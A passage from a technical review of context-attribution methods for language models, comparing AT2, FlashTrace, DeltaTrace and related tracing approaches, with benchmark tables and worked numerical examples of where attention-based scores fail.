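Yuan and colleagues describe FlashTrace, a 2026 method by Pan and colleagues, as following influence back through a limited number of reasoning steps. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Information Flow Routes, a method that measures direct contributions, on the 13 tasks released with FlashTrace. In a deletion test where lower scores are better, FlashTrace did better on 12 tasks, mostly by small margins. The largest gap was on HotpotQA, where FlashTrace scored 0.033 and Information Flow Routes scored 0.075. On a variant of the test that also takes the size of the attribution scores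 into account, FlashTrace did better on only four of the ten synthetic tasks.

These results don't show how much tracing would add to a learned weighting of heads. Walker and Ewetz left out surrogate models, and they count AT2 as one. VTRACE's seven baselines leave out VSTREAM and every other learned head weighting, and the comparison in *DeltaTrace* doesn't include one either. The omission matters because the VTRACE and DeltaTrace tests measure the probability of the whole response, including the reasoning. AT2 could pick up some relayed influence without any tracing, by scoring the sources of each reasoning sentence and adding up the results.

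*Tokengeist* applies tracing to AT2. For each statement, it finds up to three earlier turns that score highest, treats any assistant turn among them as a new target, and repeats until it reaches a user's message or the system's instructions. In one conversation, an airline's agent tells a customer that insurance will refund the ticket. One-step attribution points to the cancellation notice just before, which doesn't mention insurance. Tracing leads back to the health reason the customer had given.

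The table shows results for customer-service conversations, in per cent. The link score (F1) measures how well a method recovers the correct connections between turns, and recall is the share of original sources it finds.

| Model and scoring method | Links, one step | Links, traced | Recall, one step | Recall, traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, average attention | 20.3 | 52.5 | 18.6 | 89.1 |
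| Llama-3.1-8B, AT2 | 17.0 | 40.3 | 21.0 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average attention | 20.6 | 55.0 | 16.0 | 88.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AT2 | 19.1 | 62.8 | 23.3 | 89.3 |

Tracing made far more difference than the choice of head weights. It raised recall from 39.8 to 76.5 per cent even for embedding similarity, which doesn't use attention. One-step recall was bound to be low, though, because a one-step method can name at most three turns. With tracing, AT2 recovered links better than average attention on Qwen2.5-7B but worse on Llama-3.1-8B. AI models annotated the correct links, so the scores measure agreement with those annotations, not the effects of removal. GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations, so the attention came from a different model reading them afterwards.

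### Words the model nearly wrote

Attention helps a model compute a probability for every possible next token before it picks one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4. The model would probably attend to evidence for both words, even though it writes only one.

Suppose the context mentions purring and a fetched stick, and one head gives each 0.4 of its attention. The model writes "cat", which had a probability of 0.5, while "dog" had 0.4. If hiding the purring divides the odds of "cat" against every other word by 8, the probability of "cat" falls to 0.11, an ablation effect of 1.5. If hiding the stick instead divides the odds of "dog" by 8, the probability of "cat" rises to 0.77, an effect of −0.43. AT2 still gives the two sources the same score if each of the other heads also attends to them equally.

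No choice of coefficients can solve this problem when the target is a single token. The model computes its attention before it picks the token, so every feature would have been the same if the model had written "dog". AT2 would therefore have given the same scores for "dog", even though the purring would have counted against that answer.

The problem is less severe for longer targets, because once the model has written "cat", its attention for the following words can favour the evidence about cats. AT2 was tested on whole sentences from models that always wrote the most probable token, so the written word at least had the most support at each step. The risk is greater for one-word answers, or when a model samples an unlikely word.

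Some methods avoid the problem by starting from the token the model wrote. Jantsch and colleagues take the vector that the model uses to score that token and carry it backwards through the layers, so "cat" and "dog" lead to different attributions. Their method did much better than average attention on film reviews, where praise and criticism support opposite verdicts, and this fits the explanation. But integrated gradients also start from the written token, and they did slightly worse than average attention on the same reviews.

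### Sources that make the answer less likely

Attention weights are never negative, so a source that lowers the answer's probability still gets some attention. AT2's negative coefficients can correct for this in some cases. Suppose a model answers that a museum is open on Mondays. An old notice, "open every day", raises the answer's logit by 3, while a newer notice about Monday closures lowers it by 2. Head M gives each notice 0.4 of its attention. Head N mostly reads corrections, and gives the old notice 0.05 and the new one 0.3. With coefficients of 10 for M and −20 for N, the scores are

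old notice: 10 × 0.4 − 20 × 0.05 = 3

new notice: 10 × 0.4 − 20 × 0.3 = −2

These match the effects exactly. But if the model instead answers that the museum is closed on Mondays, with the same attention weights, the new notice supports the answer and the old one opposes it, while AT2 still scores them at −2 and 3. A negative coefficient helps only if the head attends mainly to opposing evidence in most of the training answers. If a head attends to supporting and opposing evidence equally often, its attention is a poor guide to the sign of the effect, and no single coefficient can recover that sign.

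In the earlier formula, a token contributes aᵢ × (vᵢ · u) to the logit. The sign comes from vᵢ · u, which can be positive for one token and negative for another in the same head. AT2 replaces vᵢ · u with one number per head, so its scores can disagree with the effect of removing a token.

DeltaTrace keeps the sign by following the whole computation. It runs the model once on the original text and once with every source token replaced by the end-of-text token. It then works backwards through the network to divide the difference in the response's log-probability among the source tokens. Where two changing quantities are multiplied, it credits each with its own change times the average of the other's two values. If one rises from 1 to 3 and the other from 2 to 5, their product rises by 13, and DeltaTrace credits the first with 2 × 3.5 = 7 and the second with 3 × 2 = 6.

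The resulting scores add up to the measured difference, with negative scores for tokens that oppose the response. On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best results of seven methods on 10 of the 13 tasks in the main deletion test. But it needs two forward passes and a backward pass for each response, so it takes much more computation than AT2. Its scores are still additive, so if it treated sources A and B alike, it would give each a score of 2 whether the model needed both or either one was enough.

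The tracing methods VTRACE and CAGE both discard negative contributions. CAGE sets them to zero because Walker and Ewetz found that negative scores flipped signs and cancelled out along the paths. Some of those flips may be correct, though. If a source weakens a reasoning step that itself weakens the answer, the source supports the answer, and CAGE ignores that path.

Walker and Ewetz tested their choices on 100 questions with Qwen3-8B, using scores from removing sentences. The deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.186 for the full method, 0.212 without the scaling, and 0.214 when they also kept negative values. Most of the benefit on this measure therefore came from the scaling. Setting negative values to zero helped more clearly on a second measure with a larger model, lowering the score from 0.254 to 0.205.

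### Contexts with half their tokens missing

AT2 can also learn the wrong thing from its training ablations, because removing half of the context's tokens may make the model behave in ways it never does with the full text.

Suppose a context contains an exact six-token figure and a one-token hint that allows a rough guess. The logit is 4 when all six tokens of the figure are present. If any of them is missing, the logit is 2 with the hint and 0 without it. The model does not use the hint when the figure is complete, so removing the hint changes nothing, while removing the figure lowers the logit from 4 to 2.

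With half the tokens hidden, the figure is complete in one ablation out of 64. In the other 63 the hint matters, so its average effect is 2 × 63/64, or 1.97. Each token of the figure, like each token of the five-token code earlier, matters only when all the others are present, so its average effect is 0.09, and the figure's tokens total 0.56. A surrogate fitted to these ablations would rank the hint far above the figure, although the model used only the figure.

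AT2 may avoid part of this error because it scores the hint from the attention the hint gets in the full context. If the heads that track useful sources give the hint little attention when the figure is complete, the hint gets a low score despite the misleading ablations. AT2's good top-5 drops are also evidence that its scores are accurate when most of the context is present.

Another remedy would be to hide fewer tokens during training. If each token stayed with probability 0.95, the hint's average effect would fall to 0.53 and the figure's total would rise to about 9.8, which would put them in the right order. But 32 ablations would then hide each token fewer than twice on average, so the measurements would give much less information about each token. Cohen-Wang and colleagues say that hiding half the tokens worked well, but they don't report a comparison with other proportions.

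Replacing the hidden text with plausible text would keep the input more natural. Walker and Ewetz tested ReAGent, which does this using another language model's predictions. Without tracing, its results on their larger models were close to those of replacing sentences with end-of-text tokens. For Qwen3-8B on questions that need several steps, the deletion scores were 0.307 and 0.305. But the deletion test also replaced sentences with end-of-text tokens, which favours the simpler method. Plausible text can also introduce a new fact. If "Friday" becomes "Monday", the measured effect includes both the loss of the true day and the influence of the false one.

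A more direct check for AT2 would be to train one set of coefficients with 50% of the tokens hidden and another with 5% hidden. The two sets could then be compared on how well they predict the effect of removing one sentence from the full context.
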